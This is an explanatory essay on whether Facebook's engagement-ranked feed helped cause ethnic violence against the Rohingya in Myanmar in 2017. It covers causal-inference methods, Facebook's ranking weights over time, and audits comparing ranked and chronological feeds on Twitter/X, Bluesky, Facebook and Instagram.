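# The Evidence That Engagement-Optimizing Recommenders Caused Ethnic Violence

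## The claim and the tests a causal account must pass

A recommender system is software that selects items from a larger pool and orders them for a user. Facebook's feed is a prominent example. In the 2010s it relied on engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, react, comment or share. Human rights organisations, journalists and others have argued that engagement ranking helped cause ethnic violence. The case they cite most is the campaign of killing and expulsion that Myanmar's army carried out in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority.

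Few people dispute that Facebook carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya, but they disagree about what the platform, and its ranking in particular, added to the violence. Marzuki Darusman, the head of a UN mission investigating abuses in Myanmar, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). Amnesty International identified a mechanism in *The social atrocity* (2022), reporting that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, "proactively amplified" content that incited violence. The company, by contrast, presented itself for years as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused and that had moderated hateful material inadequately, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022).

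New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack in Johor, Malaysia, in which assailants threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement after two Facebook clips went viral. Police believe the clips triggered the attack. Even if they are right, it is unclear whether the clips spread because of Facebook's ranking or because of other things, such as the bots and fake accounts that had been pushing anti-Rohingya videos for months.

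### Myanmar in 2017

Until the expulsions of 2017, the Rohingya were the majority in northern Rakhine State, on the border with Bangladesh. Myanmar's official list of 135 "national races" omits them, and successive laws left most of them stateless. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), the authorities also restricted their travel between villages, their marriages and the number of their children. The persecution is much older than Facebook, with mass displacements in the 1970s and 1990s. Violence in 2012 drove more than 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, from their homes.

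On 25 August 2017 an armed Rohingya group attacked a military base and up to 30 security outposts, killing twelve security personnel. Within hours the army began what the authorities called "clearance operations" across hundreds of villages. Soldiers typically arrived in the early morning, fired into houses and set buildings alight. They killed and raped on a large scale. The operations wholly or partly destroyed at least 392 villages, and nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018. The UN investigators considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. The International Court of Justice has since ruled that Myanmar committed genocide (deHahn, 2026, *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*).

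Two details in the UN Human Rights Council report matter for any causal account. The army began a large build-up of troops and equipment in northern Rakhine in early August, before the attacks it said it was responding to, and the investigators took this as a sign of planning. Civilians also took part in some villages, mostly by looting and burning but sometimes by killing, and the investigators concluded that the army had orchestrated their participation too.

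For most internet users in Myanmar, the investigators wrote, "Facebook is the Internet". In the 2023 essay *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, Kissane puts the number of monthly Facebook users at a little over 7 million in 2015, at least 15 million in 2017 and about 18 million in 2018, in a country of more than 50 million people. The company did not publish national figures, and some American media gave 30 million for 2017, which Kissane doubts. On Kissane's figures, most people in Myanmar had no account, although many would have heard what was on Facebook from someone who did.

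### Four claims that often run together

The statement that Facebook caused violence in Myanmar can mean at least four things. The access claim is that the platform's presence in the country increased violence. The moderation claim is that the company's failure to remove incitement increased violence. The amplification claim is that engagement ranking gave hateful posts more exposure than another ranking would have. The ranking-causation claim is that some of the violence would not have occurred under another ranking.

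Each claim calls for a different comparison:

| Claim | What to compare the real course of events with | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same country without the platform, or with far fewer users | Violence in places that gained access earlier or later |
| Moderation | The same platform with prompt removal of incitement | What happened after inciting posts stayed up or came down |
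| Amplification | The same users and posts in a different order | Exposure to hateful posts under two rankings |
| Ranking-causation | The same users under a different ranking, followed through to violence | Attacks under two rankings |

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), a statement by a digital rights group, refers to platforms "failing to prevent organized hate". This is the moderation claim, and it is compatible with any view of ranking. Kissane makes separate charges against Meta that come close to the first three claims: it made itself the centre of online life in Myanmar despite warnings, it moderated far too little, and its recommendation algorithms and payments to publishers spread extreme material. Kissane also charges that Meta allowed a covert influence operation to run. Kissane is more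 careful about the last step, from public belief to the army's conduct, and concedes that it is "maybe unknowable" whether hostile beliefs amounted to public consent to the operations.

The claims also concern different technical parts of a platform. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) distinguish social media from recommender systems. A social network's effects also depend on how it displays posts, what controls it gives users, and how people find material through search or lists compiled by others. The paper, too, treats moderation as a separate step that removes items before the recommender selects from what is left.

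The easiest mistake is to treat evidence for the access claim as evidence for the ranking-causation claim. In 2016 Myanmar's largest telecom company launched a version of Facebook that let people read text without paying for data. Suppose a researcher found that towns where many people used it had more attacks on Muslims than otherwise similar towns where few did. That would be good evidence that access mattered. But the towns with more users would have gained private messages, groups, a channel for rumours, the pages of monks and generals, and a ranked feed all at once. The same gap between the towns might have appeared if Facebook had shown every user the newest posts first. To learn about ranking, the researcher would need to compare towns with equal access but different feeds.

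The ranking-causation claim is the hardest to establish because it depends on a chain of three links. First, the ranking rule must show people more hostile material than the alternative would. Second, the added exposure must change what some of them believe, feel or are prepared to do, or help people who are already hostile to find each other and act. Third, that change must lead to violence that would not otherwise have happened. Strong evidence for one link does not make up for a missing one. For example, a company's internal finding that angry posts travel further bears only on the first link.

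### Counterfactuals, and the question of which feed

A counterfactual is what would have happened if the supposed cause had been absent or different. Nobody can observe it, because history happens only once, so every causal method is a way of finding a substitute for it.

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish a necessary cause, without which the outcome would not have happened, from a contributing cause, which works with others to make the outcome more likely, larger or faster. Facebook was not necessary for mass violence against the Rohingya, since the expulsions of the 1970s and 1990s happened before it existed. It may still have contributed in 2017, if hostile posts drew more civilians into the attacks, made soldiers more willing to kill, or persuaded the generals that the public would approve. The answer also depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. A cause might make no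 difference to whether the campaign took place and still be necessary for the burning of one village or the death of one family. Darusman's phrase "determining role" does not specify which kind of cause or which outcome he meant. The UN mission's written report, published six months after his remark, was more guarded and called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts and messages had led to real-world discrimination and violence.

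Responsibility is a separate question from causation. A company that leaves a call for murder online after repeated complaints may be negligent even if the killing would have happened anyway.

For ranking, the counterfactual must also specify the alternative feed. Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets under one ranking rule compared with a stated alternative, such as newest first, so the amount depends on the alternative. If a user reads 20 posts a day from a pool of 200, and the pool includes 10 hostile posts spread evenly through the day, a newest-first feed will show about one of them. An engagement ranking that shows three would triple the user's exposure. But if a nationalist page posts in bursts at the hour when this user logs in, the newest 20 posts might include five hostile ones. The same ranking, still showing three, would then reduce exposure compared with newest first.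 Compared with a third feed that pushes hostile posts to the bottom and shows none, engagement ranking increases exposure in both cases.

People who run pages learn what the ranking rewards and write accordingly, so a different ranking used by everyone for five years might have changed what people wrote. An experiment that reorders today's posts for one user leaves the supply of posts unchanged, so it may provide little evidence about the effects of changing the ranking for everyone over several years.

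### How researchers look for causes

Correlation in time is a poor guide to causation here. Kissane reproduces a chart by the data analyst Raymond Serrato, who tracked a Facebook group of 55,000 members run by supporters of a Buddhist nationalist movement. Posting rose in the late summer of 2017, before the attacks of 25 August, and jumped immediately after them. The earlier rise is consistent with posts feeding the violence and the later jump with violence producing posts, but growing tension on the ground could have driven both the posts and the violence. Researchers use several study designs to distinguish these explanations.

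In a randomized experiment, researchers assign each person a feed by lottery. With enough people, the groups are otherwise alike on average, so a later difference comes from the feed or from chance. Platforms can run such experiments easily, but they usually measure clicks, opinions or feelings. Killings are too rare to show up among the participants, and no researcher could ethically try to produce them.

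A natural experiment uses an accident of history or technology in place of random assignment. If a hill happens to block the signal from a mast, the villages behind it may resemble the villages in front of it in everything except coverage, but the researcher has to show that they do.

The hill can serve as an instrument, a variable that shifts exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. Suppose villages with a clear signal have 20 percentage points more Facebook users and one more attack per 100 villages. Dividing the second difference by the first, 1/0.20, gives an estimate of five more attacks per 100 villages if everyone joined rather than no one. The estimate is invalid if the signal also affects violence in another way, and a mast that carries Facebook also carries the phone calls attackers use to organise. The estimate also applies only to places where the hill changed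 how many people used Facebook.

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. If attacks rise from 8 to 14 per 100 towns where a new service arrives, and from 7 to 10 where it does not, the estimated effect is 6 minus 3, or 3 attacks per 100 towns. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the service. An army offensive in one region would violate that assumption.

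Process tracing tests a causal explanation within a single case. The investigator checks each step of the proposed causal chain against orders, messages, logs and testimony, looking for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true and would be surprising if it were false. In Myanmar, such evidence might include records showing that the people who later burned a village got a particular rumour from the feed rather than from a friend's message. Facebook holds most of the relevant data. The UN Human Rights Council report noted with regret that the company was unable to provide country-specific figures on the spread of hate speech.

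None of these methods has settled the matter for recommenders in general. Stray and colleagues list causal inference about recommender effects among the field's open problems, partly because it is hard to separate what the software does from what users create, read and share across several platforms.

### From an effect to a share of the violence

Suppose a study does find an effect. How much of the violence does it account for? Epidemiologists answer the equivalent question about disease with the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the cause:

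attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Here RR, the rate ratio, is the rate of cases with the cause divided by the rate without it. In an invented example, towns with engagement ranking have 12 attacks per 100 towns and would have had 10 under another feed. RR is 12/10, or 1.2, so the ranking increased attacks by 20%. The attributable fraction is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, because two of the 12 attacks would not have happened under the other feed.

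That share applies only where the cause is present. If 100 towns have the ranked feed and 100 similar towns do not, the two extra attacks make up about 9% of the 22 attacks in all 200 towns. The figure is also net. If the ranking set off three attacks and prevented one, perhaps by spreading a warning, the count would still rise only from 10 to 12. We also can't tell from it which attacks were the extra ones.

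Usually no study measures the whole path from ranking to violence, so people combine estimates for separate links. If ranking raises exposure to hostile posts by 20%, and doubling exposure raises attacks by 10%, a linear chain gives about 2% more attacks, because a 20% rise is one fifth of a doubling. The attributable fraction is then 0.02/1.02, also about 2%. Moderate effects at each link can therefore produce a small overall effect. The result depends somewhat on the assumed curve. If each equal percentage rise in exposure multiplies attacks by the same factor, the answer is about 2.5%. The inputs matter much more. If the effect on exposure could lie anywhere from −10% to +50%, and the effect of doubling exposure anywhere from zero to 30%, the linear estimate ranges from −3% to +15%.

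Multiplying averages also assumes that exposure affects each person smoothly and separately, which is doubtful for mob violence. If a mob forms only once 50 people in a town have seen a rumour, a ranking that raises the number from 20 to 24 would have no effect, but the same 20% increase from 45 to 54 would produce an attack. The average effect then depends on how many towns are near the threshold, and an estimate from calm towns would miss it.

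The same average can also result from a large increase concentrated in a few people. Average exposure to hostile posts rises by 20% if every user sees a fifth more of them, or if 99 users in 100 see no change and the other sees 21 times as many. The second pattern is far more dangerous if that one user is a likely attacker, but it may matter less than the first if the user is a solitary enthusiast who would have sought the material out anyway.

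Users also affect each other. A man who sees a rumour in his feed may repeat it in person to neighbours who have no account, or whose feeds an experimenter has changed. Such spillovers make the groups in an experiment more alike, so comparing them can understate the effect of changing everyone's feed.

The most serious difficulty for Myanmar is that a given percentage increase in attacks need not mean the same percentage increase in deaths. The government's inquiry counted 192 dead in the Rakhine violence of 2012, which the UN investigators thought too low, while an estimate for 2017 is up to 10,000. Evidence about what makes local riots slightly more frequent may have little bearing on whether generals launch a campaign on that scale. Suppose that a country has a 10% chance of such a campaign in a given year, and that ranking raises it to 10.2%. This is again a 2% increase, and if a campaign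 kills 10,000 people, it adds 20 expected deaths a year. Such campaigns are far too rare for any statistical comparison to distinguish a 10% chance from a 10.2% chance, so process tracing is the main way to investigate the 2017 campaign itself.

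## How an engagement-ranked feed chooses what to show

The order of a feed matters because few people scroll to the end. Instagram, which Facebook owns, reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

Facebook (2021) described the process in an engineering post. When a user opens the app, the software gathers every post friends, groups and followed pages have shared since the last visit. It adds older posts the user never reached, and posts the user has seen if friends have since begun discussing them. The average user has more than 1,000 candidate posts a day. Integrity checks then pick out posts that may need special handling, and a lightweight model cuts the list to about 500.

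For each remaining post, larger neural networks estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Their inputs include the type of post, the user's past behaviour and the user's relationship with the author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Here i numbers the possible actions, and Σ means "add up over all of them". P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user, on seeing the post, will take action i. The weight wᵢ is the number of points for that action, which can be negative for some actions, such as hiding a post. The score is therefore the expected number of points each time this user sees the post.

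In an invented example, a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a comment 15. These weights resemble real ones. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that Facebook once valued a reaction at five likes and even a one-character comment at 15.

| Post | P(like) | P(reaction) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45 |
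| Ethnic rumour | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.80 |

The feed shows the rumour first, although the photo would draw more responses. If 100 similar users saw both posts, the photo would get about 23 likes, reactions and comments, and the rumour 14. But nine of the rumour's 14 would be reactions or comments, which earn more points than likes.

Now suppose the company sets the weight for reactions to 0 and the weight for comments to 1. The photo scores 0.21 and the rumour 0.08, so their order flips even though the user, posts and predictions haven't changed. If the company sets reactions to 0 but leaves comments at 15, the rumour still leads by 0.50 to 0.35. The photo overtakes it only when a comment is worth less than 7.5 likes.

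The formula does not distinguish approval from hostility, so a comment that rebuts the rumour adds as many points to the post's score as one that calls for revenge.

Platforms try to compensate with demotions, which lower the score of a post that other software has flagged as probably false, hateful or otherwise harmful. Halving the rumour's score to 0.40 would put it just below the photo. But halving has little effect on a post with an enormous score. According to Merrill and Oremus, a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. On Facebook's scale an average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

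After sorting the posts by score, the software makes a final adjustment to the order for variety, so that a user does not get several videos in a row.

A small change in a post's position in a feed can greatly change its reach, because each person who sees it may reshare it. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 10% cut in the chance that users saw a post barely changed its spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The figures are artificial, but they show why a post's score for one user is a poor guide to its total audience.

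### Facebook's rules before and after August 2017

Facebook was ranking its feed long before the violence of 2017. In 2010 it used a short formula called EdgeRank, which favoured close contacts, newer posts and certain types of post. Engineers set the weights by hand. Machine learning replaced the formula around the start of 2011. Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for ranking, estimated in MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* that the model had as many as 100,000 weights by 2013. In June 2015 the company also began considering how long people spent on a story, according to Digiday.

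*Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, by the Facebook engineers Zhang and Chen (2016), is the best public description of the feed's ranking rules before 2017. They wrote that likes, clicks, comments and shares had historically been among the main factors. From February 2016, the feed would combine the probability of those actions with the probability that the user wanted to see the story near the top. Facebook estimated the second probability from surveys that asked people to rate stories from one to five stars. The feed of 2016 and 2017 therefore ranked stories by predicted engagement, partly corrected for what people said they wanted. In June 2016, Facebook also told users that it put posts from friends and family towards the top.

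Facebook launched five emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", in February 2016. At first any reaction would count much like a like, according to Krug (2016), in *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed*. A year later the company announced that reactions would count slightly more than likes, as The Next Web's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s* (2017) reported. The internal figure for 2017 was five times as much. Merrill and Oremus traced the later cuts:

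| Period | Angry reaction, in likes | Love reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2016 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2020 users clicked "love" about 26 times as often as "angry" (11 billion times a week against 429 million), so the extra weight went mostly to posts that people loved. It made a difference to a hostile post only if the post drew an unusual amount of anger, as the invented rumour does.

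Facebook announced its best-known change to the feed on 11 January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the feed would favour what friends and family shared over material from publishers and brands, as reported in Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). The company called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

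A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had about five words or more. Facebook adjusted the total for closeness, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment between strangers earned nine points. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a measure of the change's success, while the Knight First Amendment Institute reconstructs a ranking formula that applies the same kind of weights to predicted actions.

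Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the people who wrote them would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, rather than what readers found worth reading.

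The January 2018 change came after the August 2017 operations in Myanmar, so it cannot have helped cause them. Facebook did not adopt the metric as a goal until November 2017. During the operations, the feed used the engagement predictions and survey ratings of 2016, the preference for friends and family, and probably the fivefold weight on reactions.

Much of the best-known evidence about Facebook's ranking concerns the rules introduced in 2018, and it applies to 2017 only if the earlier rules had similar effects. A company spokeswoman told CNN that the 2018 change was no "sea change", since the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. If so, the later evidence is more relevant to Myanmar. But the change also gave posts from friends more weight relative to posts from publishers, which may have mattered more in Myanmar than elsewhere. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar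 quoted by Metz, said that people in Myanmar saw Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network.

From 2018, the ranking rules began to differ by country and type of post. By that September, Facebook had chosen 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more video, after finding that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. In 2019 it added surveys in which users said whether a post was "worth your time", according to Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021).

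In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the role of "downstream MSI" for civic and health posts. This term raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. By then, Hagey and Horwitz reported, changes were also under way in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. A leaked, undated Facebook post proposed dropping the term for all posts in such countries, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

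Since then the feed has moved further from a user's own connections. Drawing on a leaked memo and an executive's interview, Wallaroo Media's *Facebook News Feed Algorithm History* describes a 2022 plan to recommend posts regardless of where they came from. Meta now publicly lists more than 100 prediction models, including ones that predict comments, shares, viewing time and whether a post is worth the user's time. The software ranks posts from the user's connections, mixes in recommended posts from strangers, then adds ads. A separate tab shows the newest posts first.

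### Two feedback loops

The feed predicts what a user will react to from their past behaviour, which depends partly on what it ranked highly before. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) gives the example of a user who often likes a sister's photos, so the feed starts placing her posts nearer the top. The same process works for a page that posts rumours about a minority. Each reaction raises the predicted probability of another, which moves the page's next post up the feed, where the user is more likely to see it and react again.

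Posts that the user never sees produce no engagement data. A prediction that the user will ignore a moderate neighbour's posts is therefore rarely tested if those posts always rank at the bottom. People also pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so engineers have to separate interest in a post from the effect of its position. Some platforms counter this feedback loop by deliberately showing users unfamiliar material. The loop does not prove that a feed has changed anyone's tastes, because software that had detected an existing taste for hostile posts would produce the same pattern.

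The software can also learn from a negative reaction as if it were a positive one. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, but the click would bring them more of it. In Myanmar, a "haha" on a serious post was an insult, according to a December 2019 internal note that Metz described. Facebook's formula at the time gave "haha" the same weight as "love".

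In the second loop, the people who write posts adapt to the ranking. Facebook's page statistics showed owners the reactions to each post, so a publisher could learn what gained reach without knowing any of the weights. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) calls the result "engagement-bait", which is often misleadingly sensational material that people create to provoke a response.

In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". His example was a post about things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the 2018 ranking change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the ranking rules,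 and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. They are good evidence that publishers believed the ranking rewarded provocation and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking rewarded it.

Facebook's engineers had expected the ranking to limit attempts to game the feed. Zhang and Chen warned pages in 2016 that encouraging lots of clicks would probably bring only temporary gains, because the ranking would adjust. The adjustment was sometimes slow. People posted comments of a single full stop to game the feed, and these kept earning points until the revisions of late 2020.

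### Which parts of Facebook are recommenders

A post can reach a person through many parts of a platform, and software chooses the material in only some of them.

| Part of the platform | What determines what the user gets | Recommender system? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed ranking | Software orders posts from the user's connections | Yes |
| Group and page suggestions | Software picks groups and pages the user has not joined or followed | Yes |
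| Autoplay | A setting starts the video; software may choose the next one | Only when software chooses the next video |
| Paid ads | Advertisers pay and set a target audience; software selects among eligible ads | Yes, often a separate one |
| Following a page | The user decides | No |
| Private messages | The sender decides | No |

Ads need separate treatment because, as Stray and colleagues point out, the software that selects them often has a different objective from the software that selects other content. An advertiser can also pay to show a post to more people than would have seen it based on its score alone.

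According to *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), the feed in April 2018 still consisted of stories from friends, followed pages and joined groups. A post from an unfamiliar page could appear if a friend reshared it. Ranking in that period therefore mostly ordered material that users or their friends had already selected. The present feed also recommends posts from strangers, so studies of it concern a system that chooses from a much wider pool.

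A man in Rakhine in 2017 might have read a rumour on a page he followed. The post would also have been eligible to appear in a newest-first feed, so the ranking could only have changed how likely he was to reach it. If Facebook had suggested the page to him, a recommender would have helped bring him the rumour, but changing the feed's weights would not have undone that suggestion. If a cousin had instead sent him the rumour in a private message, no recommender would have chosen it for him, although the cousin might have found it near the top of a ranked feed.

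## Whether ranking for engagement shows people more hostile posts

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, is the easiest place to test the amplification claim because it offers users a mostly chronological feed alongside the ranked one. Much of the independent evidence therefore comes from Twitter rather than Facebook.

### Audits of Twitter and X

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including which emotions its author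 expressed and whether the author was hostile to a political out-group (the side the author opposed).

The ranked feed was more hostile than the chronological one, scoring 0.24 standard deviations higher on both out-group hostility and partisanship. The gap in anger was 0.47 across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. A standard deviation here is the usual spread of scores in the chronological feed. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.24 would put the average ranked tweet above about 59% of the chronological ones, and 0.75 would put it above about 77%. So the two feeds overlapped a good deal, except in how angry their political tweets were. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets instead of the readers.

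Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. So at least for politics, the ranking did not show users what they said they wanted to see.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so that the person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one and contained less out-group hostility, but it was also more one-sided. Nearly all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the ranked feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided,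 though they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

That drawback is worrying where ethnic hatred is concerned, since a reader who dislikes a minority may be content to see attacks on it. But the result for political parties may not hold for ethnic groups. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and others, who found that engagement ranking tilted feeds towards the user's own race or religion, while ranking by stated preferences reduced the tilt.

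A newer audit had a similar result on hostility. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. A language model operated the accounts, playing 14 invented Americans whose age, background and politics came from census and survey data. It read each post and, in character, liked it, followed the author, read the replies or moved on. Each account visited both feeds every day.

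| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Change in the ranked feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +14% to +70% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +24% to +42% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +9% to +20% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +16% to +32% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −15% to +2% |

A post counted as polarising only if it set social, political, religious, sexual or racial groups against each other in a moral conflict. That is about as close as any of these audits comes to measuring ethnic incitement. The ranked feed contained about 18 or 19 such posts in every 100, instead of 14.

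The ranking raised toxic content by 80% for left-leaning accounts and had no detectable effect on it for right-leaning ones, a difference that is not visible in the averages. Milli and colleagues' audit, by contrast, found an increase in out-group hostility for users on both sides. The two audits used different measures, and the 2024 audit used new accounts, with a language model reacting to the posts. The researchers told the model to respond to at least one post in five, which was a reasonable way to trigger personalisation but may have changed how much hostile content the accounts were shown.

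Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the claim, that ranking favours extremists in general. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment in which Twitter and outside academics moved about 2 million users to a chronological feed. Ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified members of extreme groups.

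### What a chronological comparison leaves out

X's chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, while its default, ranked feed reorders those posts and adds others from strangers. In 2023, about half the posts considered for the ranked feed came from strangers (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), one of the few audits from outside the United States, found that by early 2025 strangers wrote 80% of the posts the ranked feed showed. It also found more content from the far-right AfD in that feed than from any other party, and attributed this partly to how much engagement the party's posts received and partly to factors it could not identify.

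The X audits therefore measure the effect of ranking plus the effect of a wider pool of posts. Facebook's feed in 2017 drew on a much narrower pool, so some of the increase seen on X may not have occurred on Facebook.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Several hundred also let the researchers capture the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists' posts were 27% more common in the ranked feed than in the other, and news organisations' posts were 58% less common.

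When the researchers switched some participants from the chronological feed to the ranked feed, those participants began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, by the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. Years of ranking could similarly lead users to follow more hostile accounts, and an audit that compared the two feeds on a single day would make those follows look like the user's own choice.

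A one-day comparison also cannot detect changes in what people write. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used a statistical forecast to estimate what would have happened without several of Facebook's ranking changes. After a 2016 change meant to favour personal posts, pages produced more political content than forecast. This is hard to interpret because a US presidential election was under way, and a forecast based on earlier years may not fully account for that.

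In 2024, a team led by William Brady of Northwestern University ran an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. The team wrote the ranking themselves, so they didn't have to guess how a company's software worked. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* explains that they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds. One ranked posts for engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less prominence to the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. Over the eight weeks around the US election, the engagement feed showed people more moral outrage and more political and toxic content, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). The third feed reduced this exposure without making the platform less enjoyable.

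This is strong evidence that engagement ranking can amplify hostility, because the researchers knew exactly how each feed worked. But it does not cover the worst material. The study's supplement, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), says that the team filtered out hate speech before ranking anything. The study also admitted only people who wrote in English. The "toxic" posts in the experiment had therefore passed a working English-language filter, while much of the concern in Myanmar is about posts that such a filter would have removed.

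X's ranking has changed since all of these audits. According to Li and Gao, the company released new code with an updated prediction model in January 2026. In August it published weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 points to 5. X still scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but the 39% increase in toxic content may not apply to the feed of late 2026.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

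The experiment closest to the Myanmar case in platform, though not in country, took place on Facebook and Instagram in late 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, worked with Meta to give a sample of consenting American users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the standard one. The changes in content went in different directions, as figures in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) show:

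| Content | Usual share on Facebook | Change under the chronological feed | Usual share on Instagram | Change under the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |

The experiment measured changes relative to the standard feed, so the effect of ranking has to be recalculated relative to the chronological feed. A 43% fall in uncivil content means that Facebook's ranking had increased its share by about 75% (1/0.57 ≈ 1.75). By the same arithmetic, ranking reduced the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by about 41% and the share of political posts by about 13%.

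These figures are shares of the feed, and people on the chronological feed also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. In the project's figures, the group with the standard feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while the chronological group spent 37% more, so the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the standard group. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion, the chronological group would have seen about 55% fewer uncivil posts. They would also have seen about 9% fewer political posts, even though politics made up a larger share of their feed, so whether the ranking "amplified" politics depends on whether one measures the number of posts or their share of the feed.

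Facebook's ranking software promotes rudeness but holds back untrustworthy sources, probably in part because Facebook demotes some content, and a website with a bad record is much easier to demote than an insulting post by an individual user. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reported a similar result from a companion experiment. When researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but users saw more uncivil content. On this evidence, incivility and misinformation reach people in partly different ways, so findings about one don't reliably apply to the other.

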